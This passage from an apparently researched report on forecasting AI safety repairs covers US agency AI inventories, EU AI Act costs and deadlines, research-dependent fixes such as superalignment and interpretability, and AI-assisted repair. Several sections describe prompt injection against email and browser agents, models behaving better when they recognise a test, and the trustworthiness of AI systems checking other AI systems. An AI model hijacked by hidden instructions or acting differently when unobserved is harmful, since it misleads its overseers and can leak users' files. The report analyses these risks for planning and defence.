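Agencies can also meet a deadline like this by reducing the number of systems it covers. The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft assistants as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. Agencies across the government listed 110 systems as "presumed" high-impact but not actually high-impact.

FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes several changes in the department's July update. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard records it had already filled in. ICE moved a licence plate reader back to pilot status, although it had been in operation since September 2025. ICE also retired Hurricane Score, a program it had used since 2019 to rate how likely immigrants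 were to abscond.

Some of these decisions may have been right. Retiring a risky program can be the safest and cheapest repair, and a search tool may not deserve the same scrutiny as a program that rates people. But a forecaster who counted all these decisions as completed repairs would conclude that safeguards are faster and cheaper to install than they are. Regulators' forecasts likewise sometimes proved too high because companies had done less than the rule required.

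Waivers have mattered less so far. FedScoop found one clear example, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Department of Energy had waived an independent review. M-25-21 requires agencies to recertify each waiver every year, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. Homeland Security's newer directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, and Bowman objected that these waivers have no expiry date.

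#### How much was really done

AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts the safeguards that agencies reported for the 445 high-impact systems in OMB's 2025 data. Agencies reported completed testing for 45 systems, impact assessments for 37, independent reviews for 37 and an appeal process for 16. They left the fields blank for about 71 percent of the systems.

The data show 37 finished impact assessments out of 445, or 8 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the official figure of more than 80 percent in December 2024. Agencies can't have undone the assessments, so a likelier explanation is that many didn't copy their earlier work into the new form. Veterans Affairs alone had 215 of the systems, many of them not yet deployed, and the data may predate the records it added in April. The data therefore can't establish how many assessments are missing or whether the finished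 ones were good.

GAO reached a similarly limited result for Homeland Security, finding the required information in the department's January 2026 inventory, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that the department has failed to meet even minimal standards of transparency. Both could be partly right, since "in progress" counts as an answer on a form but gives the public very little information.

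### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, regulates AI systems by how they are used and has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but Article 111 gives providers of models released before that date until 2 August 2027 to comply. This is one of the few legal deadlines written specifically for legacy models. Some providers will probably withdraw their old models by then instead of documenting them.

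The EU AI Act's high-risk rules, which cover uses such as hiring and school admissions, were due to apply from August 2026. In mid-2026 the EU amended the Act and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for most of these uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). Certain older AI generators had to start marking their output as artificial by 2 December 2026, but it is too soon to know how many complied.

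As passed in 2024, the Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. For public authorities, the exemption is only temporary. A company could therefore avoid the cost of retrofitting an old system by leaving it alone, which discourages updates that would make the system safer.

#### What the estimates cover

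In 2021 the research institute CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone, studied the Act's likely costs for the Commission. They estimated €29,277 a year for each high-risk system, which was 17 percent of what such a system cost. The Commission's own proposal used a lower figure of €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Others have since produced much higher numbers:

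| Who made the estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2021 | €9,000 to €14,500 | Compliance and verification for one system |
| The Commission's consultants, 2021 | €29,277 a year | One system, if the company does none of the work already |
| The same consultants | €193,000 to €330,000, then €71,400 a year | A new quality management system for the company |
| Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, 2021 | Up to €400,000 | A small firm with one product, including quality management |
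| German AI Association, 2025 | €300,000 a year | Certification and staff |
| Standard Intelligence, a vendor, 2026 | €55,000 to €110,000 a year | Upkeep of one system at a small organisation |

The German figure comes from the notes to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, cites a more recent estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system and attributes it to the Commission.

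Much of the disagreement is about quality management, the written procedures a company uses to control how it builds and checks its products. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff left this cost out because they thought most companies making AI already had such procedures. The think tank included it. For a company with one system, the consultants' figures imply an initial cost about eight to twelve times as large if it has no such procedures as if it does. The choice between the estimates therefore depends mostly on whether a company already has them.

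The think tank also put the total cost to Europe at €31 billion over five years. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) replied that the think tank seemed to have applied the 17 percent to all AI spending, when only about a tenth of systems would be high-risk. Correcting this alone would reduce the total to about €3 billion. The total would fall further because many companies already do some of the required work.

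For general-purpose models, the cost of compliance looks small next to the cost of building them. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated it at 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the investment, which would be €70,000 to €1.34 million for a €100 million model.

Nobody can compare the high-risk estimates with actual costs yet, because the rules don't apply until December 2027. The industry and think tank figures are higher than the Commission's. Industry forecasts for earlier safety rules were usually higher too, and they usually turned out to be too high. But a company fitting safeguards to an old system may have to reconstruct records it never kept, and an estimate based on new systems would leave out that cost.

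### Missed deadlines and moved ones

A government may change a date because the work is late or because politicians want a different policy. Only the first kind of change is evidence about how well people forecast the work.

| Deadline | What happened | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| US safeguards, December 2024 | 206 of 227 systems got extensions | Unfinished work |
| US safeguards, end of those extensions | New deadline of April 2026 | New administration rewrote the rules |
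| US inventories, 2 December 2025 | Moved to 28 January 2026 | Government shutdown |
| US safeguards, April 2026 | Homeland Security reported in July | Unfinished work, perhaps partly the shutdown |
| EU technical standards, April 2025 and August 2025 | Missed both times | Unfinished work |
| EU high-risk rules, August 2026 | Moved to December 2027 | Late standards and political pressure |

The EU standards, which are meant to tell companies in detail how to satisfy the high-risk rules, are the clearest case of a missed deadline. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023 and expected them in April 2025, 23 months later. The bodies published the first one in October 2026, after 41 months, and were still working on the rest. The time ratio is therefore 1.8 for the first standard and will be higher for the full set. Some of the delay came from a change of scope, since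 the Commission revised its request in June 2025 to match the final law.

The reasons for postponing the high-risk rules are harder to separate. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, cites delays in the standards and in naming national authorities to enforce the rules. But the European Commission was also cutting regulation to make European companies more competitive, and its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) presents the amendments as part of that effort. The law professor Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time.

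The late standards alone could justify a postponement about this long. The original plan gave companies 16 months between receiving the standards and having to follow the rules. The new dates give them 14 months from the first standard and less from the others. Politics may explain why the EU chose to wait instead of enforcing the rules without standards. If the remaining standards arrive late in 2027, companies will again have too little time to prepare.

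Two American deadlines will soon provide another test. In early December 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. A company can hire an auditor in a few weeks, so this deadline should be fairly easy to meet. But the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which the auditors may have to audit against, are not due until 31 January 2027. If those standards are as late as Europe's, the companies could meet their deadline long before the criteria for passing an audit are set.

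## Repairs that depend on unsolved research

Europe's standards bodies were late, but nobody doubted that they could write the standards. Some AI repairs are harder to forecast because nobody knows how to make them. Wallich and Douglas, who proposed the register of debt cards, give the example of a gap that would take "six months to five years of research, if it is possible at all". The tenfold range makes budgeting hard, but the bigger problem is that the gap may be impossible to close.

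An uplift can't correct for the possibility that nobody ever works out how to make a repair, because it only moves the forecast completion date later. Forecasters also calculate uplifts from finished projects, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues left terminated projects out of their IT data.

### A model with a chance of no solution

Let p be the chance that nobody finds a solution. Let F(t) be the chance that researchers find one within t years if the problem is solvable. Then

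chance of a repair within t years = (1 − p) × F(t)

Suppose p is 30 percent and the median time for solvable cases is two years. The chance of a repair within two years is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 percent. An even chance requires F(t) to reach 0.5/0.7, about 71 percent, so the overall P50 comes later than two years. An 80 percent chance would require F(t) to reach 0.8/0.7, or 114 percent, which is impossible, so there is no P80 date. The chance of a repair stays below 70 percent however long the company waits.

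Finding the actual P50 takes an assumption about how the completion times are spread. Suppose they follow a lognormal curve and researchers solve 90 percent of the solvable cases within five years, the top of Wallich and Douglas's range. The results then depend on p as follows:

| Chance of no solution | P50 | P80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 years | 3.7 years |
| 10% | 2.2 years | 4.8 years |
| 20% | 2.5 years | None |
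| 30% | 3.0 years | None |
| 50% | None | None |

The P50 moves slowly at first, so a forecaster who reports only the P50 could miss most of the risk. Applying the 58 percent uplift that British guidance gives for the P80 of IT schedules would extend a two-year estimate to 3.2 years. With p at 30 percent, the repair would have about a 52 percent chance of being finished by then.

Each year without a solution also makes it more likely that there will never be one. The chance rises from 30 percent at the start to 46 percent after two years, 60 percent after three, and 81 percent after five. On these assumptions, a team that is five years into a two-year problem has probably been working on something it can't solve, even if it feels nearly done.

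The 30 percent is invented, and in a real case it would be somebody's judgement. It also has to cover the chance that the problem is impossible, that it is too hard for the people working on it, or that the organisation stops funding the work before they solve it.

### Superalignment in four years

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, announced a team that aimed to solve the "core technical challenges" of superalignment within four years. Superalignment, one of the hardest problems in the field, means getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. The team planned to build an automated researcher roughly as capable as a human one, then use large amounts of computing power to run it on the rest of the problem. OpenAI promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement, and warned that success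 was not guaranteed.

The team lasted about ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power…*, reported that the team never received anything close to the promised share, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. One of them said nobody had defined how to count the share, which could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

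According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), OpenAI said its other research teams would take on the safety team's work. The four years don't end until July 2027, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong.

It doesn't look likely to come true, though. In January 2026, Leike, now at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem was still unsolved but increasingly looked solvable. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He also thought researchers were unlikely to soon develop a satisfactory theory of how models generalise from their training, at least without help from more powerful AI.

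It could also be hard to judge in 2027 whether OpenAI has succeeded. In a footnote to its 2023 announcement, OpenAI said that solving the problem includes convincing the machine learning and safety community that it has been solved. That standard is reasonable for something this important, but the community could disagree, and OpenAI named no test that would settle the matter.

The team never got its computing power, so the episode also shows little about whether four years was a sensible estimate. It does suggest that organisations drop research programmes for reasons unrelated to how hard the research is. A forecaster who asks only scientists for p will probably get a figure that leaves out this risk.

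### Interpretability by 2027

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote that the company's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He himself bet strongly that within five to ten years it would become an "MRI for AI", a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced systems.

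The 2027 date is a goal, while 2030 to 2035 is a forecast for a similar-sounding target. The forecast is the better range for planning a repair that depends on interpretability. The 2027 date is more like the prediction Buehler and colleagues asked their students to make assuming everything went well.

The amount of work left was also uncertain. Anthropic had found more than 30 million "features", patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, in a medium-sized model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, so the company had mapped perhaps 3 percent of the total. The older repair programmes also had incomplete inventories, but here nobody knows how many of the missing features matter for safety.

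According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on fully understanding how models work. It now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that the company needs ways to monitor thinking that newer models no longer write down. Another is that people want to know why Claude has misbehaved in particular incidents. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

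The change could help Anthropic reach its 2027 goal, because a tool can detect a problem without anyone fully understanding the model. It is less encouraging for a repair that needs the full "MRI". Either way, checking whether the tools detect "most" problems requires some idea of how many there are. Anthropic has tried one way around this, in which one team deliberately put a fault into a model and other teams looked for it. Several found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. With enough planted faults, Anthropic could calculate a detection rate, although faults that arise in training may be harder to find than planted ones.

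### Prompt injection with no finish date

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI reads. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about its AI web browser, compared the problem to scams and said it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company expected to keep working on it for years. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections… may never be fully 'solved'*, reported that this raised the question of whether AI agents can ever operate safely on the open web.

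OpenAI's forecast implies a p close to 1 in the model for a complete repair. But the company was optimistic about reducing the risk, which is a different job with a much lower p. An owner can forecast the cost of getting the rate of successful attacks below a chosen level, and the yearly cost of keeping it there. It would be a mistake to enter either figure on a debt card for the claim that the agent can't be hijacked.

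The acceptable attack rate may also fall over time. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. An attack rate that was tolerable when an agent could only summarise web pages may be too high once it can move money.

### Research programmes as a reference class

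These forecasts are too few and too recent to estimate p from. A forecaster could instead look at older research programmes that set a target date before anyone knew how to meet it.

In 1958 the British physicist John Cockcroft announced that his team had achieved controlled fusion and predicted commercial fusion power in about two decades. He had to withdraw the announcement within months. Sixty-eight years later there is still no commercial fusion plant, so the ratio of actual to predicted time is at least 3.4 and rising. Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s failed to produce the intelligent computers it was meant to, but the Manhattan Project did produce a bomb. The Moon landing is a less useful comparison, because much of that work was doing what engineers already knew how to do on a much larger scale.

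We can't estimate a reliable failure rate from famous programmes like these, because people remember triumphs and spectacular failures but forget projects that quietly lost their funding. The examples still make a p of zero hard to defend.

A better reference class would include every programme of a certain kind, whatever its outcome. The expert on Kahneman's curriculum committee remembered similar teams, which were the start of such a class. About 40 percent of them gave up, and the rest took seven to ten years. If the finishing times were spread evenly over that range, the P50 was 8.5 years for the teams that finished and 9.5 years for all the teams. There is no P80 for all the teams, because only about 60 percent finished.

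The reference class should also include programmes that are still running. Leaving out fusion because it has no completion date would remove the kind of case the forecaster needs to know about. When patients are still alive at the end of a study, medical researchers record that they survived at least that long. A forecaster can record fusion as "not finished after 68 years" and use the same statistical methods.

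Anthropic's recent research goals show how such a record might look for AI safety. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building a method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to do at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the target date as 1 January 2027 and the company's confidence as "moderate", because this was a research problem. Anthropic finished on 6 October 2026, for a time ratio of 0.72. It moved the date for another goal, the first phase of its "Moonshot R&D" projects, from 15 May to 30 September 2026 because it had decided to use the resources elsewhere.

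| Forecast or goal | Date set | Target | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve superalignment's core challenges | July 2023 | July 2027 | Unsolved, original team gone |
| Interpretability detects most problems | April 2025 | 2027 | Team's priorities changed |
| Full "MRI for AI" | April 2025 | 2030 to 2035 | Too early to judge |
| Fully solve prompt injection | December 2025 | Probably never | Too early to judge |
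| Match the bug bounty | February 2026 | January 2027 | Finished in October |

The bug bounty goal is the only one in the table that its owner has finished. Anthropic started with a technical path in mind and a plan to judge success by comparing its own findings with the bounty's. Anthropic also wrote the report, so the report isn't independent confirmation, but everybody could see what it had to establish. The goal was also to find weaknesses, which is easier than making sure that none remain.

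### The objection from mathematics

Past research programmes may be a poor guide to research done with AI. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record for a whole year was four. An estimate of how many of these problems would still be open at the end of 2026 would have been badly wrong if it had been based on mathematicians' past progress. A forecaster who sets p for a safety problem from the history of fusion could be making the same mistake.

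This is a good reason to lower p for some repairs. How far to lower it depends on whether anyone can tell when the problem is solved. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, so an AI system can try very many approaches and keep the one that works. Many safety repairs have no such check. Pachocki writes that current training methods generally improve skills that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure. Leike reports that his team spent much of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", where answers are hard to judge, and made little progress.

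Leike doesn't think this rules out rapid progress on alignment, because researchers have made parts of it measurable. His team has one AI system try to provoke another into misbehaving while a third judges the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025. He calls the measure very imperfect. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, for example, though his best guess is that this explains only a small part of the improvement.

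He also argues that people only need to build an AI researcher that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to continue the work, rather than align a superintelligence directly. Human researchers could still read and understand what it did. A reader replied that copies of one model would tend to make the same subtle mistakes, whereas human research groups catch errors partly because they make different ones. If the reader is right, a second copy's check of the first would be much weaker evidence than a computer-checked proof.

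Two other differences limit the comparison. First, a mathematician can settle a conjecture by finding a counterexample, and about a fifth of the AI results in a wider set of 300 problems were counterexamples. A proof that no repair can work would save the owner of a faulty AI system research money but leave the fault in place. Second, a repair may stop working, unlike a proof, because the developer keeps retraining the model and attackers keep looking for ways around its defences.

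The results in mathematics should lower p most for repairs with a clear test, such as showing that a piece of code has no flaw of a specified kind. They should lower it much less for repairs that require showing something like "this model will behave well when it knows nobody is watching".

### A budget, a review date and a fallback

A company can't promise a date for a repair that depends on unsolved research, but it can decide how much to spend looking for the repair, when to reconsider, and what to do about the danger in the meantime.

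Suppose the maker of the agent from the first section, which can read and send email, wants to claim that hidden instructions can never make the agent leak a file. The debt card is marked "paydown unknown". The company sets aside $1 million a year for research. Until the research succeeds, a person has to approve every message the agent sends, which costs $800,000 a year in staff time and lost customers. The approval requirement is a fallback restriction, meaning a limit on what the system may do that keeps people safe if the research fails.

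With p at 30 percent and the same completion times as before, the research money buys less and less:

| Period | Chance of a solution, if there is none yet | Average research cost | Cost divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 3 | 50% | $2.3 million | $4.6 million |
| Years 4 and 5 | 26% | $1.7 million | $6.5 million |
| Years 6 and 7 | 11% | $1.9 million | $16 million |

The average costs are below the full budgets because the company stops paying if it finds a solution early. A solution saves the $800,000 a year that the restriction costs. Research in the first three years would take about six years of those savings to pay for itself, which may be worthwhile. Research in years six and seven would take about 20, and few AI products will last that long in their present form. The third year is therefore a sensible review date, and the company would need unusually promising results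 to continue past the fifth. Partial results can change the calculation in either direction, so reviewers should update p based on the researchers' findings as well as the time that has passed.

The company can still give its board a figure. The first three years will cost at most $3 million for research, plus $2.4 million for the restriction, or $5.4 million in all. The restriction could run over budget, but it involves ordinary work like reviewing messages, so it makes sense to add an uplift to that amount based on past projects.

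The superalignment team's experience suggests writing the budget in units that somebody can check. If OpenAI had promised a specific number of chip-hours each year, the team could have shown within months that it wasn't getting them. Anthropic's postponed goal suggests bringing the review forward whenever managers move money or staff elsewhere, because the old forecast assumed resources the project no longer has.

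The restriction has to work without the missing research. Telling the agent to ignore suspicious instructions doesn't meet this requirement, because nobody knows how to make it do so reliably. OpenAI advises users of its Atlas browser to keep the agent logged out of their accounts when the task doesn't need them, which limits the damage even if an attack succeeds. The company also designed the agent to ask for confirmation before certain steps, such as buying something or sending an email, but this works only if the user reads the request properly.

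Restrictions also make a product less useful, so the people selling it will want to lift them. If the review date arrives and nobody has agreed what happens next, the easiest choice is to declare the partial result good enough. The company can guard against this by specifying at the start which test the research must pass before the restriction is lifted, and by giving the decision to lift it to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on sales of the agent.

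## Whether AI-assisted repair changes the record

Most of the overrun data in the earlier sections date from before AI could write much software. The projects in the largest IT dataset finished between 2002 and 2014. Someone forecasting a repair in late 2026 could reasonably object that the old figures describe a way of working that hardly exists any more.

The objection has good evidence behind it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged as of May 2026, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at roughly 90 percent for the team behind Claude Code, the company's coding tool. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two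 years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take 12 hours.

In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, or about one working day per fix, but nobody did the same job by hand for comparison. Anthropic also counts these fixes as work that would not have happened otherwise, so the alternative was probably to leave the errors alone.

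Even if AI has made repairs much faster, the old overrun ratios could still hold. The ratio of actual to estimated time stays the same if AI halves both, and it rises if people expect more help from AI than they get.

### What the trials found

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment. It followed 16 experienced developers through 246 tasks and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, but it increased their time by 19 percent. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

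If a task took 100 minutes without AI, the developers would have expected it to take 76 minutes with AI, but it would have taken 119, or 1.57 times their estimate. The ratio was almost the same, 1.6, for the students in the earlier study of honours theses.

The slowdown finding is now dated. Becker and colleagues at METR collected their data between February and June 2025, when a leading model could manage tasks of about an hour and a half. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by 18 percent for the ten developers who had taken part in the first experiment and by 4 percent for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals run up to 9 percent more time, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

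METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also discouraged people from joining. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, where AI would have saved the most time.

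A reanalysis of the same data suggests that developers have some idea of where AI will help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a time saving of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. A forecaster would still want a measured saving before using the developers' predictions.

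People's own estimates are much higher. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for extra jobs they would not otherwise have bothered with, such as making an interactive dashboard for their data. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers' estimates in the first trial had been.

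The tools have kept improving since then. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. A time saving measured with one model may therefore be well out of date once the next is released. Because both groups used AI, the pilot can't show how much time either model saves over working by hand.

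The most detailed outside assessment of a laboratory's pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also concerns new models' progress on tasks with clear answers, while a repair to an old model may have no clear answer and must be handled by more people.

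### Why faster coding need not mean faster repair

If coding makes up a share s of the effort in a repair, and AI makes coding k times as fast, then

remaining effort = (1 − s) + s/k

If coding is 40 percent of the effort and AI makes it ten times as fast, the total effort falls to 64 percent of the original (0.6 + 0.04). Even if coding were instant, 60 percent of the effort would remain.

| Coding's share of the effort | Coding twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
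|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 82% | 80% |
| 40% | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| 60% | 70% | 46% | 40% |
| 80% | 60% | 28% | 20% |

Once coding is ten times as fast, speeding it up further saves little, and most of the uncertainty is about what share of the work is coding. Forty percent may be too high for a large repair, since testing alone took at least half of the effort in the Year 2000 repair.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a more optimistic formula to estimate how much Anthropic's eightfold increase in code raises its research output. He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other inputs. For instance, a researcher might run ten quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Under these assumptions, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the research output. If extra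 code couldn't make up for other inputs at all, output could at most double.

Under Kwa's formula, making 40 percent of the work ten times as fast would reduce the total effort to about 40 percent (10^−0.4) of the original, instead of 64 percent. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions, and he notes that AI may simply write longer code for the same result. His formula also seems better suited to research than to repair, because a company can't use more code to replace a regulator's approval or three months of watching for another leak.

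Data from companies fit the less optimistic formula better. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times between January 2021 and March 2026. After a firm adopted coding agents, its engineers wrote 30 percent more lines of code and submitted 23 percent more updates for review. The number of finished jobs rose slightly, but the rise could easily have been chance, and the data rule out one of more than 12 percent. These are averages for whole firms, including engineers who rarely used the tools, so a team of heavy users might do better.

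Chen and Stratton trace the missing output to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and had more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of updates for revision. The formula above assumes the other steps stay the same, but review took more time. If review is 25 percent of the effort in a repair and takes a fifth longer, the remaining effort in the 40 percent example rises from 64 to 69 percent.

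Another study found a larger benefit and the same pattern. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, in which AI tools increased developers' coding activity by up to 180 percent, but developers started only 50 percent more projects and released only 30 percent more software. App stores received more new apps, but users didn't download or review more of them.

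#### Finding faults faster than anyone can fix them

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model to search important software for flaws. The model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks, and Anthropic concluded that the slow step in cyber defence had already moved from finding vulnerabilities to patching them. To forecast repairs from the number of vulnerabilities found, one would also need to know how many had patches and how many users had installed them.

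The effect on waiting times can be large. Suppose AI finds 1,000 flaws a month in a company's products, and the company can test and install 300 patches a month. After a year, 8,400 flaws are waiting, which would take another 28 months to clear even if AI found no more. Writing each patch in a minute instead of a day wouldn't help, because testing and installation set the pace. A schedule for each repair has to include its time in the queue, during which an attacker with a similar model may find the same flaw.

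#### Whether review will speed up too

Anthropic is trying to use AI for the slow steps as well. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes several layers of automatic checks and AI review, with human approval depending on how risky a change is. The aim is to spend less time on manual review without causing more faults. InfoQ had reported a month earlier that a single change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, which human reviewers could hardly have done in weeks.

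When Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its claude.ai website. That is impressive, since skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but the other two thirds would still have reached users. A company that dropped human review because of this result would risk missing bugs in its repair.

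AI could also make the rare repairs that cost ten times their estimates either more or less common. If those overruns come from one fault spreading through connected parts, an AI system that can trace and fix hundreds of small faults might stop the spread cheaply. But the Claude Code team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its code any more, and an engineer who doesn't know how the parts connect will find it harder to predict what a fix might break. The studies above measured speed and output, so they don't show whether extreme overruns have become rarer.

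A forecaster shouldn't assume that AI can take over a whole repair just because it does well on separate tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tested six leading models on actual work from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Leaving the debt for future AI

If AI keeps getting better at repairs, a company might do best to wait. Today's safety debt would take little work to fix in a year or two, and engineers could work on something else in the meantime.

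Suppose a repair would cost $500,000 now, and the company expects AI to reduce the effort to 64 percent of its current level within a year. Waiting would then lower the cost to $320,000. But if new features make the job a quarter larger in the meantime, the repair will cost $400,000, and waiting will save only $100,000. If leaving the system unrepaired for the year also carries a 2 percent chance of causing $10 million of harm, the expected harm is $200,000, twice the saving. At a 1 percent chance, the expected harm would equal the saving, and few companies know their risks well enough to tell 1 percent from 2 percent.

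Wallich and Douglas object to waiting on two grounds. The first is that harm done in the meantime can't be undone. The calculation above treats all harm as something that can be compensated for later, which is reasonable for a lost file but not for a death.

They also object that the AI doing the repair must itself be trustworthy. This matters most when the debt concerns trust in AI. If a company can't tell whether its models behave well when nobody is watching, it can't safely hand the problem to another model with the same weakness. The objection is much weaker for something like a faulty permission system, because engineers can test the repair without trusting the AI that wrote it.

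The best reply is that people can use an untrusted helper if they can check its work, and that AI has begun to produce safety research they can check. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Wallich and Douglas raise a similar difficulty, since people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best each method closed. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 in computing.

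The result has limits that matter for the proposal. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The agents also had a clear way to tell whether an attempt had worked, as in AI's recent results on open mathematical problems. METR (2026) made a similar distinction when it tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. It found the model a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

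So the reply works for debt whose repayment people can verify, but it doesn't address harm in the meantime. A fallback restriction can deal with that separately. If the agent can't send email without approval, waiting a year for a better repair causes some inconvenience but adds little danger. Waiting is much harder to defend when the company leaves the system unrestricted, because it is then relying on someone building an AI that doesn't exist yet before an accident happens.

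### Adjusting the forecast

A forecaster should shorten only the steps where someone has measured a time saving from AI. The best measurements come from the organisation's own recent repairs. Engineers' impressions are a poor substitute, since the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The forecaster should also check whether the engineers' estimate already assumes help from AI, to avoid subtracting the same saving twice.

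The engineers estimated that repairing the leaking customer-service assistant in the first section would cost $400,000, and ten past repairs gave a P80 of $720,000. If coding is 40 percent of the work, and the company's records show that AI now cuts coding costs by a quarter on similar jobs, the engineers' estimate would fall by 10 percent to $360,000.

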